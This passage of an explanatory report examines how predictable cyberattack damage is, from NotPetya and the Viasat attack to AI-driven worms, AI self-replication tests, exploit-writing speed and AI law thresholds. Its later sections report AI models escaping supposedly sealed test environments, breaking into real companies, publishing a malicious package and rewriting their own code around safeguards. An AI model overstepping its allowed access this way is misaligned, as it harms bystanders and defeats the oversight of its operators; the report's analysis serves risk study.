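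HermeticWizard was also worse at spreading. It used no exploit and had two ways to spread. One used Windows' remote administration tools, and the other relied on a few obvious passwords that ESET thought would rarely work. Copies on newly infected machines did not repeat the wider search of the local network. The makers may have wanted to avoid another NotPetya, or they may have written a weak worm in a hurry. It might still have crossed borders if they had released it inside a multinational with one large, poorly protected network.

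#### Viasat

An attack on the American satellite company Viasat on the morning of the invasion did not use a worm. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders entered the network that managed its KA-SAT satellite internet service through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent commands to many customers' modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and most of the affected modems went offline within about 45 minutes.

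The attack affected only one part of Viasat's network, which served mainly households, and not the government customers that Viasat managed directly. The modems did not infect anything else, and a factory reset could repair them. Even so, the attack disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Russia denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

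Some of the modems connected wind turbines to Enercon, the German company that maintained the turbines. Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. That is about the capacity of ten large nuclear reactors, though wind farms rarely run at full capacity.

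According to Enercon's statement on evwind, the turbines kept generating electricity because they could regulate themselves. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reported that the company still needed almost eight weeks to reconnect 95% of them. If the turbines had needed the satellite link to run, the same attack could have caused a serious loss of power.

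Once the intruders controlled Viasat's management network, they could probably have counted the modems they were about to disable, but they could not have learned from that count what each modem was connected to. Limiting how far an attack spreads does not limit its consequences, because people and machines that the attacker never touches may depend on the machines the attack disables.

### What NotPetya may have cost Russia

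An attacker who ignores harm to foreigners might still fear harm to its own country. In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer estimated that NotPetya had cost Russia about $245 million. He based the estimate on the losses of Western companies:

1. He put Maersk's loss at 1% of its revenue in 2017 and Merck's at 0.65%, after insurance payments.
2. He applied these percentages to Rosneft and to Sberbank, a large Russian bank that NotPetya also hit. The result was a combined loss of $880 million to $1.4 billion.
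3. Because neither company's main operations had stopped, he took only 20% of the lower figure, or about $180 million.
4. Merck, Maersk, Saint-Gobain and FedEx accounted for 73.5% of the losses he could trace worldwide. He assumed that Rosneft and Sberbank had the same share of Russia's losses, and $180 million ÷ 0.735 is $245 million.

Johansmeyer also assumed that there were 20 Russian victims, twice as many as he knew of. He started from a list of 80 victims in Russia and Ukraine and assigned 75% of them to Ukraine, which was its share of infections worldwide. The number of Russian victims affects only how he divides the last $65 million among the 18 smaller ones, at about $3.6 million each, and not the total.

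He concludes that fear of spillover (damage beyond the intended target) is overdone. In his view, NotPetya was the closest the world has come to the worst case, yet the attacker, the target and the bystanders all absorbed their losses. He therefore thinks governments should reconsider their taboo on offensive cyber operations.

The estimate is very uncertain. Johansmeyer admits that any percentage used in the third step would seem arbitrary. Taking 5% of the lower figure would have given a total of $60 million, and taking 50% of the higher figure would have given about $950 million.

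Johansmeyer's treatment of insurance matters even more. An insurance payment shifts a loss to the insurer without reducing it, and Merck's property insurers were still disputing its claim years later. Johansmeyer puts Merck's loss before insurance at about 5% of revenue. Using 5% for both Russian companies would raise the total to $1.9 billion. That must be too high, because Russia reportedly lost $1.85 billion to all cyberattacks in 2017, but it shows how much the total depends on how insurance is treated.

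Johansmeyer has better support for his claim that the loss was small for a country of Russia's size. Even three times his estimate would be only 0.047% of Russia's annual economic output. But this does not show that fear of spillover is exaggerated.

He acknowledges that NotPetya is a single case. It first spread through Ukrainian tax software, which relatively few companies in Russia had reason to use. A worm that first spread through software common in the attacker's own country could do far more damage there. National output is also a poor measure of harm to a particular victim. The attack on Heritage Valley's hospitals had no noticeable effect on the American economy, but it may well have affected their patients.

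Johansmeyer also treats the lack of a "meaningful" public response from countries outside the conflict as a sign that the damage was minor. But several governments publicly blamed Russia, the European Union imposed sanctions and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. Governments may also have held back for other reasons, such as the risk of escalation.

The most important problem is that his estimate of Russia's loss covers only the harm to the attacker. By his count, Ukraine lost up to $560 million and foreign companies lost more than $4 billion. His figure for the companies is higher than what they reported, partly because it includes Merck's insurance claims and puts FedEx's loss at $1 billion. If he is right that Russia lost only $245 million, others bore almost all of the harm, and the attackers had little financial reason to be more careful. That makes a similar attack more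 likely, which is a reason to take spillover more seriously.

### The rule against indiscriminate attacks

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. It also forbids weapons that an attacker cannot aim at military targets or whose effects it cannot limit to them. Michael Schmitt, lead author of the *Tallinn Manual* on international law in cyber conflict, argued soon after the outbreak that NotPetya was probably a war crime if Russia was responsible. His co-author Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer speaking in a personal capacity, explained their reasoning in CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*.

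Biller had no doubt that the law applied, because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. Some victims, such as power companies and airports, could have had military uses, but he and Schmitt saw no evidence that disabling them had given Russia a military advantage. Banks, news organisations and civilian hospitals would rarely be lawful targets. Biller also said that with self-replicating malware "you have no control". That is a fair description of NotPetya but not of all such malware, since Stuxnet copied itself widely and sabotaged only the equipment it was designed to attack.

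The dispute is about whether NotPetya was an "attack". Many of the rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks, which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", according to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*. Biller said Western lawyers generally agree that a cyber operation is an attack if it kills or injures people or causes physical damage. They disagree about operations that permanently disable equipment without physically damaging it, and even more about those that disable it only temporarily.

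NotPetya falls into this disputed area. It destroyed data and disabled tens of thousands of computers, but Maersk could reuse most of its affected machines after reinstalling their software. If lost data and weeks of disruption do not count as violence, the ban on indiscriminate attacks did not cover NotPetya, however widely it spread.

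## Are AI-driven operations harder to predict than worms?

In an AI-driven operation, an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps of a cyberattack. Predicting which machines it will enter is harder than it was for WannaCry, because the system can try a different method on each one. The total number of machines it enters may be no harder to predict. When researchers in Toronto ran an AI worm 15 times on the same test network, the number of machines it took over varied fairly little. But they had built that network themselves, and forecasters rarely know a real network nearly as well.

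### One flaw or many

WannaCry and NotPetya each carried a fixed set of techniques. Anyone with a copy of WannaCry could list the ways it got into a machine, and a forecaster who knew how many machines lacked Microsoft's March 2017 patch could have put an upper limit on most of its spread.

An AI system can search a machine for whatever weakness it has, such as an old flaw, a reused password or a badly configured database. Nicolas Papernot, the computer scientist who led the Toronto team, said in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that defenders would have to anticipate every weakness a device might have.

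Suppose a company has 1,000 connected computers, and each of ten possible weaknesses is present on a random 5% of them. A worm that exploits only one weakness can enter 50 computers. If the company fixes that weakness everywhere, the worm can enter none. An AI system that can exploit any of the ten can enter about 400 computers, and fixing one weakness everywhere reduces this only to about 370. The AI system could enter fewer computers if most of the weaknesses were on the same neglected ones.

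With 50 such weaknesses, about 920 of the 1,000 computers would have at least one. Knowing how many computers were patched against any single flaw would then be almost useless to a forecaster, because nearly every machine the system could reach would be vulnerable. The forecast would depend much more on network topology.

Papernot also expects attackers to exploit machines they once ignored. A human hacker wouldn't spend time on an old laptop in a basement, but an AI system could take it over and attack more valuable machines from there. He stressed that a person still has to launch the system. The decision to attack is therefore as hard to forecast as it was for BlueKeep.

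### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested their worm on 33 simulated computers with no route to the internet. These were servers, workstations and smart devices, some running Linux and some Windows. The worm used an open-weight AI model from 2025, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The model was small enough for a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI systems. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days without human intervention.

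| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines taken over | 23.1 |
| Machines to which the worm copied itself | 20.4 |

The worm therefore took over 70% of the machines and copied itself to 62%. The paper gives 73.8% for machines taken over, but that seems to be a share of the 31.3 identified weaknesses, not of the 33 machines. Copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

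Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit them. The researchers had given it a way to look up published information, including exploit instructions for at least two of the flaws, so it was not discovering them itself. Even so, a laboratory that tested such a worm on the day of its release could not list the methods it would be using a month later, which is an important difference from WannaCry.

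#### How regular were the results?

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most failures came from mistakes in the model's code, not from a bad choice of method. The worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. But about 30% of the machines were not taken over during the week, so some must have been much harder to enter than others.

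The totals varied less than the individual attacks. Guan and colleagues report averages of 23.1 ± 3.9 machines taken over and 20.4 ± 3.2 copies. Someone who had watched the first few runs could probably have forecast the next total to within a handful of machines, without knowing how the worm would enter any of them. But that forecast would apply only to the same worm on the same network.

The AI worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas NotPetya infected about 20,000 of Merck's machines in five minutes. The AI worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target, and infections at first grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially. A real worm may spread even more slowly, because it would have to capture GPUs, whereas the test runs used a shared pool. Guan and colleagues expect better hardware and models to shorten the time.

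A slower attack gives defenders a chance to respond, which makes its final size harder to forecast. NotPetya infected every machine it could reach at Maersk before anyone could react, so the staff's alertness hardly affected the number infected. If a worm needs five days to spread, that number depends on whether somebody notices it on the first day or the fourth.

#### What the test left out

The researchers had planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine. Any machine could connect to any other, and the network had no antivirus program, active firewall or security team. The worm's makers had also deliberately left out features that would have concealed it.

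The worm also needed machines that could run the model. Five of the 33 machines simulated computers with suitable GPUs, and the rest sent their requests to such machines. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up a new copy of both itself and the model in 69% of 32 attempts. Data centres and research groups often have such GPUs, but many offices have none. An office could probably stop this version of the worm by cutting its connection to the machine that ran the model.

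Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the work "at best a lab-based proof of concept" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He thought even basic monitoring could have detected some of the worm's scanning and repeated attacks. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University said the claim that the worm could target almost any device was technically correct but misleading, since the same is true of any malicious code that reaches a vulnerable machine. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology was more worried, arguing that patching one weakness achieves little when the worm can look for another.

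Agee is right that nobody should use the 62% as a forecast for a real company. A network with few weak machines and a working security team would almost certainly lose a smaller share. But Vazdar's point still holds, because it concerns the variety of methods, and the worm did use many. That variety makes the value of any single patch harder to judge, even if the worm spreads less than it did in Toronto.

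In the experiment, the worm several times changed its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers had expected that it might interfere with any safeguard on the machines it controlled, so they used controls outside those machines to keep the experiment isolated. Such a worm might also change or remove a kill switch or expiry date written into its code, whereas WannaCry's check for a web address was the same in every copy.

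### Self-replication tests

Whether a model can copy itself depends heavily on the model. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks, such as obtaining computing power or copying a model's files. They found that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each model to break into a server, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

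Models often refuse to take part in an attack. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates, but their counts also allow a calculation that includes them:

| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
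| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The open-weight models copied their own files. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, because their makers keep the parameters secret. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can keep repeating or rewording a request after a refusal, so the higher rate is the better guide for these models.

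Each rate is based on 25 to 85 attempts, so the rates are rough. GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. But chance cannot explain the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months. A forecaster who applied Opus 4's measured success rate to an attack in early 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

Guan and colleagues found another reason to distrust tests of a model by itself. Earlier researchers had dismissed models small enough for one GPU as too weak for this kind of attack. The Toronto worm used such a model, with software that organised the model's work and gave it the technical details it lacked. Attackers usually keep such software secret, so testers who run the same model with simpler software could badly underestimate what an attacker can do.

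#### Chains of copies

To spread like a worm, each copy must be able to copy itself. Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India. Each machine had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

This demonstration shows that a chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one would succeed. If each step had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. A worm can spread despite failed attacks because each copy can attack several machines. At a 33% success rate, a copy that attacks four similar machines makes 1.3 new copies on average, which is enough for an outbreak to grow.

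The machines were very easy targets because each ran a web application with one simple flaw and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

File size is another obstacle. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the files to be copied came to about 119 gigabytes. Copying them would take at least 16 minutes over a fast, one-gigabit-per-second office connection, and a security team could well notice. The Slammer worm of 2003, by contrast, fitted into a single message. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, therefore thought that criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic danger than a large model spreading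 across the internet. Size is less of an obstacle for the Toronto design, in which only the machines that ran the model needed the large files.

#### Television boxes

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published experiments with much cheaper hardware. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that cheap television boxes could run capable models, and that small models might soon be able to spread across such devices by themselves. Anthropic thought this spread might be only months away (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets*, 2026).

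Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) pointed out that the experiments did not show a fully autonomous worm in the wild. Anthropic's timing is a guess, and the warnings about BlueKeep show how such guesses can fail. But if the company is right about the hardware, the need for powerful GPUs will not limit AI worms for long. Forecasters would also have to count household devices, many of which have poor security and owners who never update them.

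### Tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. These incidents are the best evidence of how an AI-driven operation can reach outsiders when its operators believe it is confined. They were not outbreaks, and nobody has reported that any of the models copied itself.

OpenAI's disclosure came first. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reported that several of OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day and had entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

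Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, covering 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. According to TechSpot, these incidents involved six runs.

#### How the models got out

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to a partner company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. TechSpot attributes this to a misunderstanding.

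In separate incidents, one model got into a company's working database, another published a malicious software package, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before it was removed (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*).

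Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about the network topology, and NotPetya's makers may have made a similar mistake about companies' internal networks. In the Claude tests, a model with an open-ended goal found the forgotten connection and used it. Nobody could have listed the owners of the 15 systems beforehand, because they became victims by downloading a package from a public source.

More small-scale testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if these runs had been scattered at random, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any. The incidents also went unnoticed for months. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement.

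#### What Anthropic concluded

TechSpot reported that Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security and admitted that its models were not "perfectly aligned". Anthropic's September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered four such incidents. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. It also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents.

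In the first three incidents, only the most recent model involved recognised that a target was real and stopped without being told to, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. This could mean newer models are better at noticing real targets, but Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so correcting the network misconfiguration at Irregular would not have prevented this.

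Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies.

All the Claude models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public versions, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's assistant would do such things. They may be a better guide to military or criminal operations, whose planners would also want a model that does not refuse. Planners could examine a conventional worm's code to see which machines it would attack, but with an AI system they would have to rely on its judgement about what belongs to the target and on their own knowledge of what it can reach.

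### Hours to an exploit, days to a patch

AI also changes how many machines are vulnerable when an attack begins. Attackers can compare software before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then write an exploit for machines that don't have the patch yet. This used to take experts weeks. In 16 of 25 cases that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, it took a month or more.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how quickly Anthropic's models could do it. They gave the models 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows:

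| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Claude Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model usage fees.

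Installation is much slower. Firefox fixes appeared in the browser's public code a median of 19 days before users received them. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and does not force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues think most organisations are slower. An attacker with such a model could therefore have an exploit while most machines were still vulnerable.

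However, their comparison with WannaCry is misleading. They cite the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and the outbreak as an example of how long attackers used to need. But WannaCry's makers used a leaked exploit and did not have to work out the flaw from the patch, so being able to do that faster would not have helped them much.

The tests also did not include a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploits. The Windows flaws all give more control to an attacker who is already on the machine. The Firefox exploits worked against one component of the browser, not the complete program. Turning either into a self-spreading attack would take further steps. The results are good evidence that writing exploits has become faster and cheaper, but weaker evidence that worms will follow patches within hours.

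Faster exploits also make one type of forecast less reliable. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it fixes. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. In most cases it only caused a crash, but it built a complete exploit for one flaw rated unlikely.

Very fast exploitation could make the size of the vulnerable population easier to estimate. A survey of machines running the affected software would have greatly overestimated the number vulnerable to Code Red, partly because many owners had presumably installed the patch. If an attack came within hours of a patch, hardly anyone would have installed it, so the vulnerable population would be much larger, and the number of machines running the software would be a reasonable estimate of it.

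### How AI could make damage easier to predict

#### Choosing targets

Unlike NotPetya, an AI system could read the documents on a machine, work out which organisation owns it, and leave if that organisation is not the target. Guan and colleagues mention that governments could in principle build this check into an AI worm. If it worked, an attacker could predict the direct damage better than NotPetya's makers could, because the worm would not accidentally infect organisations like the Danish shipping company that NotPetya hit.

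The test incidents are a reason for doubt, because the Claude models had evidence that they were attacking real companies and discounted it. Their instructions described everything as a simulation, which made the mistake easier, but real operations can also start from wrong information. A system that identifies every machine correctly may still miss what depends on those machines, such as the wind turbines that relied on Viasat's modems.

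#### Finding and fixing flaws

In Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that AI can help fix weaknesses as well as attack them, and called the two uses "mirrors of each other". Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic has worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to find flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers do.

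Some software makers already release updates more often. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor updates. If the fix for a flaw reaches most users within days, fewer computers are still vulnerable by the time many attackers can exploit the flaw.

But in 2017 the flaw had already been found and fixed, and many hospitals had not installed the patch. AI tools that discover more flaws will lead to more patches, and hospitals that are already behind on installing them may fall further behind. The benefit depends on whether AI also helps owners test and install updates. Testing and installing are hardest for medical devices and industrial equipment, which often run for long periods between maintenance visits.

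#### Mapping networks

The Toronto results also suggest a way to make better forecasts. The worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses in a network of 33 machines. A company could run a similar system on its own network, without the attacks, and get a much fuller list of vulnerable machines than an internet scan provides.

A company could go further and run simulated attacks on a copy of its network, as Guan and colleagues did. Repeated runs would show the range of likely losses, and the company could then close some links between offices and run the attacks again. Such a trial might have shown Maersk that one administrator's password could open almost every machine.

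The results would need frequent updating, because a new model can succeed where the last one failed. The Toronto worm also made mistakes in some attempts, reporting flaws that did not exist or focusing on harmless programs and missing the real weakness.

Forecasting a worldwide outbreak would require results from thousands of companies and from the private connections between them, but few companies would publish their own weaknesses. An attacker's AI system could look for those weaknesses without permission, so attackers could forecast the damage better than the insurers and governments that have to plan for it.

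## What could a rating of an AI-driven cyber operation say in advance?

A rating made before release could state whether an operation copies itself, whether it checks its targets and who could stop it, but it could not give a useful estimate of the damage. The day before WannaCry or NotPetya was released, reasonable assumptions would have put the possible loss anywhere from tens of millions of dollars to $100 billion or more. A rater would know even less about the methods of an AI-driven operation, and would have to rely more on what the AI system can reach and what controls surround it.

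### Why planners can estimate the effects of a bomb

US military planners estimate collateral damage in five steps, as Romanosky and Goldman explain in *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* (2016):

1. Identify the target.
2. Check whether protected people or buildings are within range.
3. Estimate the collateral damage.
4. See whether another weapon would achieve the same aim with less of it.
5. Decide whether the expected harm is too great for the military advantage.

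The estimate in step 3 is usually reliable because engineers know the bomb's physical properties. Blast pressure falls predictably with distance, and the distance at which it reaches a given level grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with eight times the yield does the same damage about twice as far away. Engineers can measure this on a test range and apply the results to a city because air behaves much the same in both places. Buildings knocked down by the blast also don't usually cause further blasts that knock down their neighbors.

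Romanosky and Goldman, writing six months before WannaCry, asked whether planners could follow the same steps for a cyberattack. They saw one reason for optimism, which was that people build computer networks and decide what each machine does, so in theory anyone could work out how the machines affect one another. In practice, networks depend on each other in ways their owners may not expect. The 2008 American operation against an extremist website caused internet outages as far away as Texas. To foresee those outages, planners would have had to map the network and its connections, and Romanosky and Goldman questioned whether planners would have the resources to do that for most operations.

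They also pointed out that the military method counts only physical harm. A planner who followed it literally could have estimated NotPetya's collateral damage at close to zero, since the worm destroyed data but left the hardware intact.

A committee of the US National Research Council had reached similar conclusions in 2009. National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of its report, makes this comparison:

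| | Bombs and missiles | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects usually matter more | Direct | Indirect |
| Can the victim reverse the direct effects? | Only by rebuilding | Often, and quickly |
| Intelligence needed for success | Usually less | Usually a lot |
| Uncertainty in planning | Usually smaller | Usually high |

The committee gave two reasons for the uncertainty. Tiny details in a machine's setup can change the outcome, and nobody can reliably predict how one failure will lead to others. Both happened when NotPetya hit Maersk. The worm got a powerful password because an administrator had logged in the day before, and the losses then spread to Maersk's customers.

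The committee's point about reversibility fits NotPetya less well. Maersk rebuilt its computers much faster than anyone could rebuild a bombed port, but full recovery still took months.

### Grading events after they happen

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit company, grades cyber events from Category 1 to Category 5, an idea it borrowed from the hurricane scale. A hurricane's category depends on its wind speed, which forecasters can measure while the storm is still at sea. People have used the wind scale to predict damage since the early 1970s, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. The centre instead bases its categories on the damage itself, so it can assign one only after losses have begun.

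The category depends on how many organisations lost at least £1,000 in their British operations and on their total loss, which includes lost business, repairs and ransom payments but not fines, according to IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The scale starts at £100 million, as SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* notes. An event that costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations is in Category 5.

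The centre completed two assessments in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*. It rated that April's ransomware attack on the retailers M&S and Co-op Category 2, with a loss of £270 million to £440 million (CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*). It rated the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover Category 3. Production lines there stopped for several weeks from late August. In October the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, apparently the largest from any cyber event in British history.

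For the Jaguar Land Rover attack, the centre's model gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending heavily on when the factories would be back to normal. That whole range falls within the £1 billion to £5 billion band that NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) gives for this grading, so the broad category was more certain than the figure. But the category is also less precise, because another event in the same band could cost more than twice as much.

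The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations, although the attackers had focused on only one. The rest were mostly suppliers and dealers.

WannaCry might not have reached Category 1. The British government estimated that it cost the NHS £92 million, which is just below the scale's minimum, though losses at other British organisations could have raised the total above it.

Computer Weekly reported that the centre aims to grade an event within 30 days. That is soon enough to help insurers and ministers respond, but too late for a planner, who needs a rating before the event.

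#### Using the scales in advance

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and sits on the grading committee, has applied the scale to an attack that has not happened. He told Computer Weekly that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has prepared access to other countries' systems, would be a Category 5 event "if realised". The article described a possible loss of more than £5 billion and tens of thousands of affected organisations. Tens of thousands may fall short of the 136,000 organisations in the definition of Category 5, so his remark seems to be more a warning than a calculation.

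The British government rates cyberattacks in advance in its National Risk Register. *Cyber* (Cabinet Office, 2023) includes scenarios for attacks on health care, telecommunications and transport. Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. Impact runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 25%. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the July 2026 update included warnings about the effects of catastrophic attacks.

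These scores are possible because the scenario specifies what goes wrong. If the register describes an attack that disables hospital systems across the country, officials can estimate the harm from the loss of hospital services. They do not have to predict whether a particular program would disable that many systems, which was the hard part with WannaCry.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also considers potential harm when it categorises incidents. According to its *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, staff use an incident's severity and possible effect on the country to decide where to send help. They can do this only after an incident comes to their attention, so this too is a tool for responding.

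### Thresholds in AI laws and company rules

AI laws define the worst risks by the size of the harm. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident:

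- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also be of a listed type. One type is a cyberattack that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight".

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

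OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with these laws, uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on the most serious risks, counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

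Suppose that an AI system had carried out NotPetya by itself. Whether the attack crossed these thresholds would depend on which estimate of the loss is right:

| Estimate of NotPetya's cost | More than $1 billion? | Hundreds of billions? |
|---|---|---|
| $850 million (Cyence, July 2017) | No | No |
| $2.2 billion (losses of nine companies) | Yes | No |
| $10 billion (White House) | Yes | No |

California's law gives a developer 15 days to report such an incident after discovering it. Fifteen days after NotPetya's release was 12 July 2017. Cyence's estimate came out that month, and the White House did not publicly put the damage in the billions until February 2018. A developer acting in good faith could have concluded that the worm was below the threshold and not reported it.

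The word "property" adds to the uncertainty. Under the law, it includes intangible property, which might cover destroyed data, but lost sales are harder to fit under "damage to, or loss of, property". Of the $92 million that NotPetya cost the software company Nuance, only $24 million was for repairs. If repairs made up the same share of all nine companies' $2.2 billion, they would total less than $600 million. The result could therefore depend on whether a court reads the law broadly enough to include lost sales.

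NotPetya would not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. Neither would any other cyber event since 1998, because even SoBig, the most expensive on Johansmeyer's list, cost an estimated $73 billion. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address smaller harms and that it set the threshold high to give the worst risks enough attention. That aim is reasonable, but the high threshold means that no one can use past cyberattacks to test how well the company predicts severe harm.

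California's law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not apply to a lawful American military operation. It covers only "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, so a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion word fragments, would need about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. The Toronto worm ran on a model small enough for one GPU, and most models of that size are probably exempt.

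### From test results to losses

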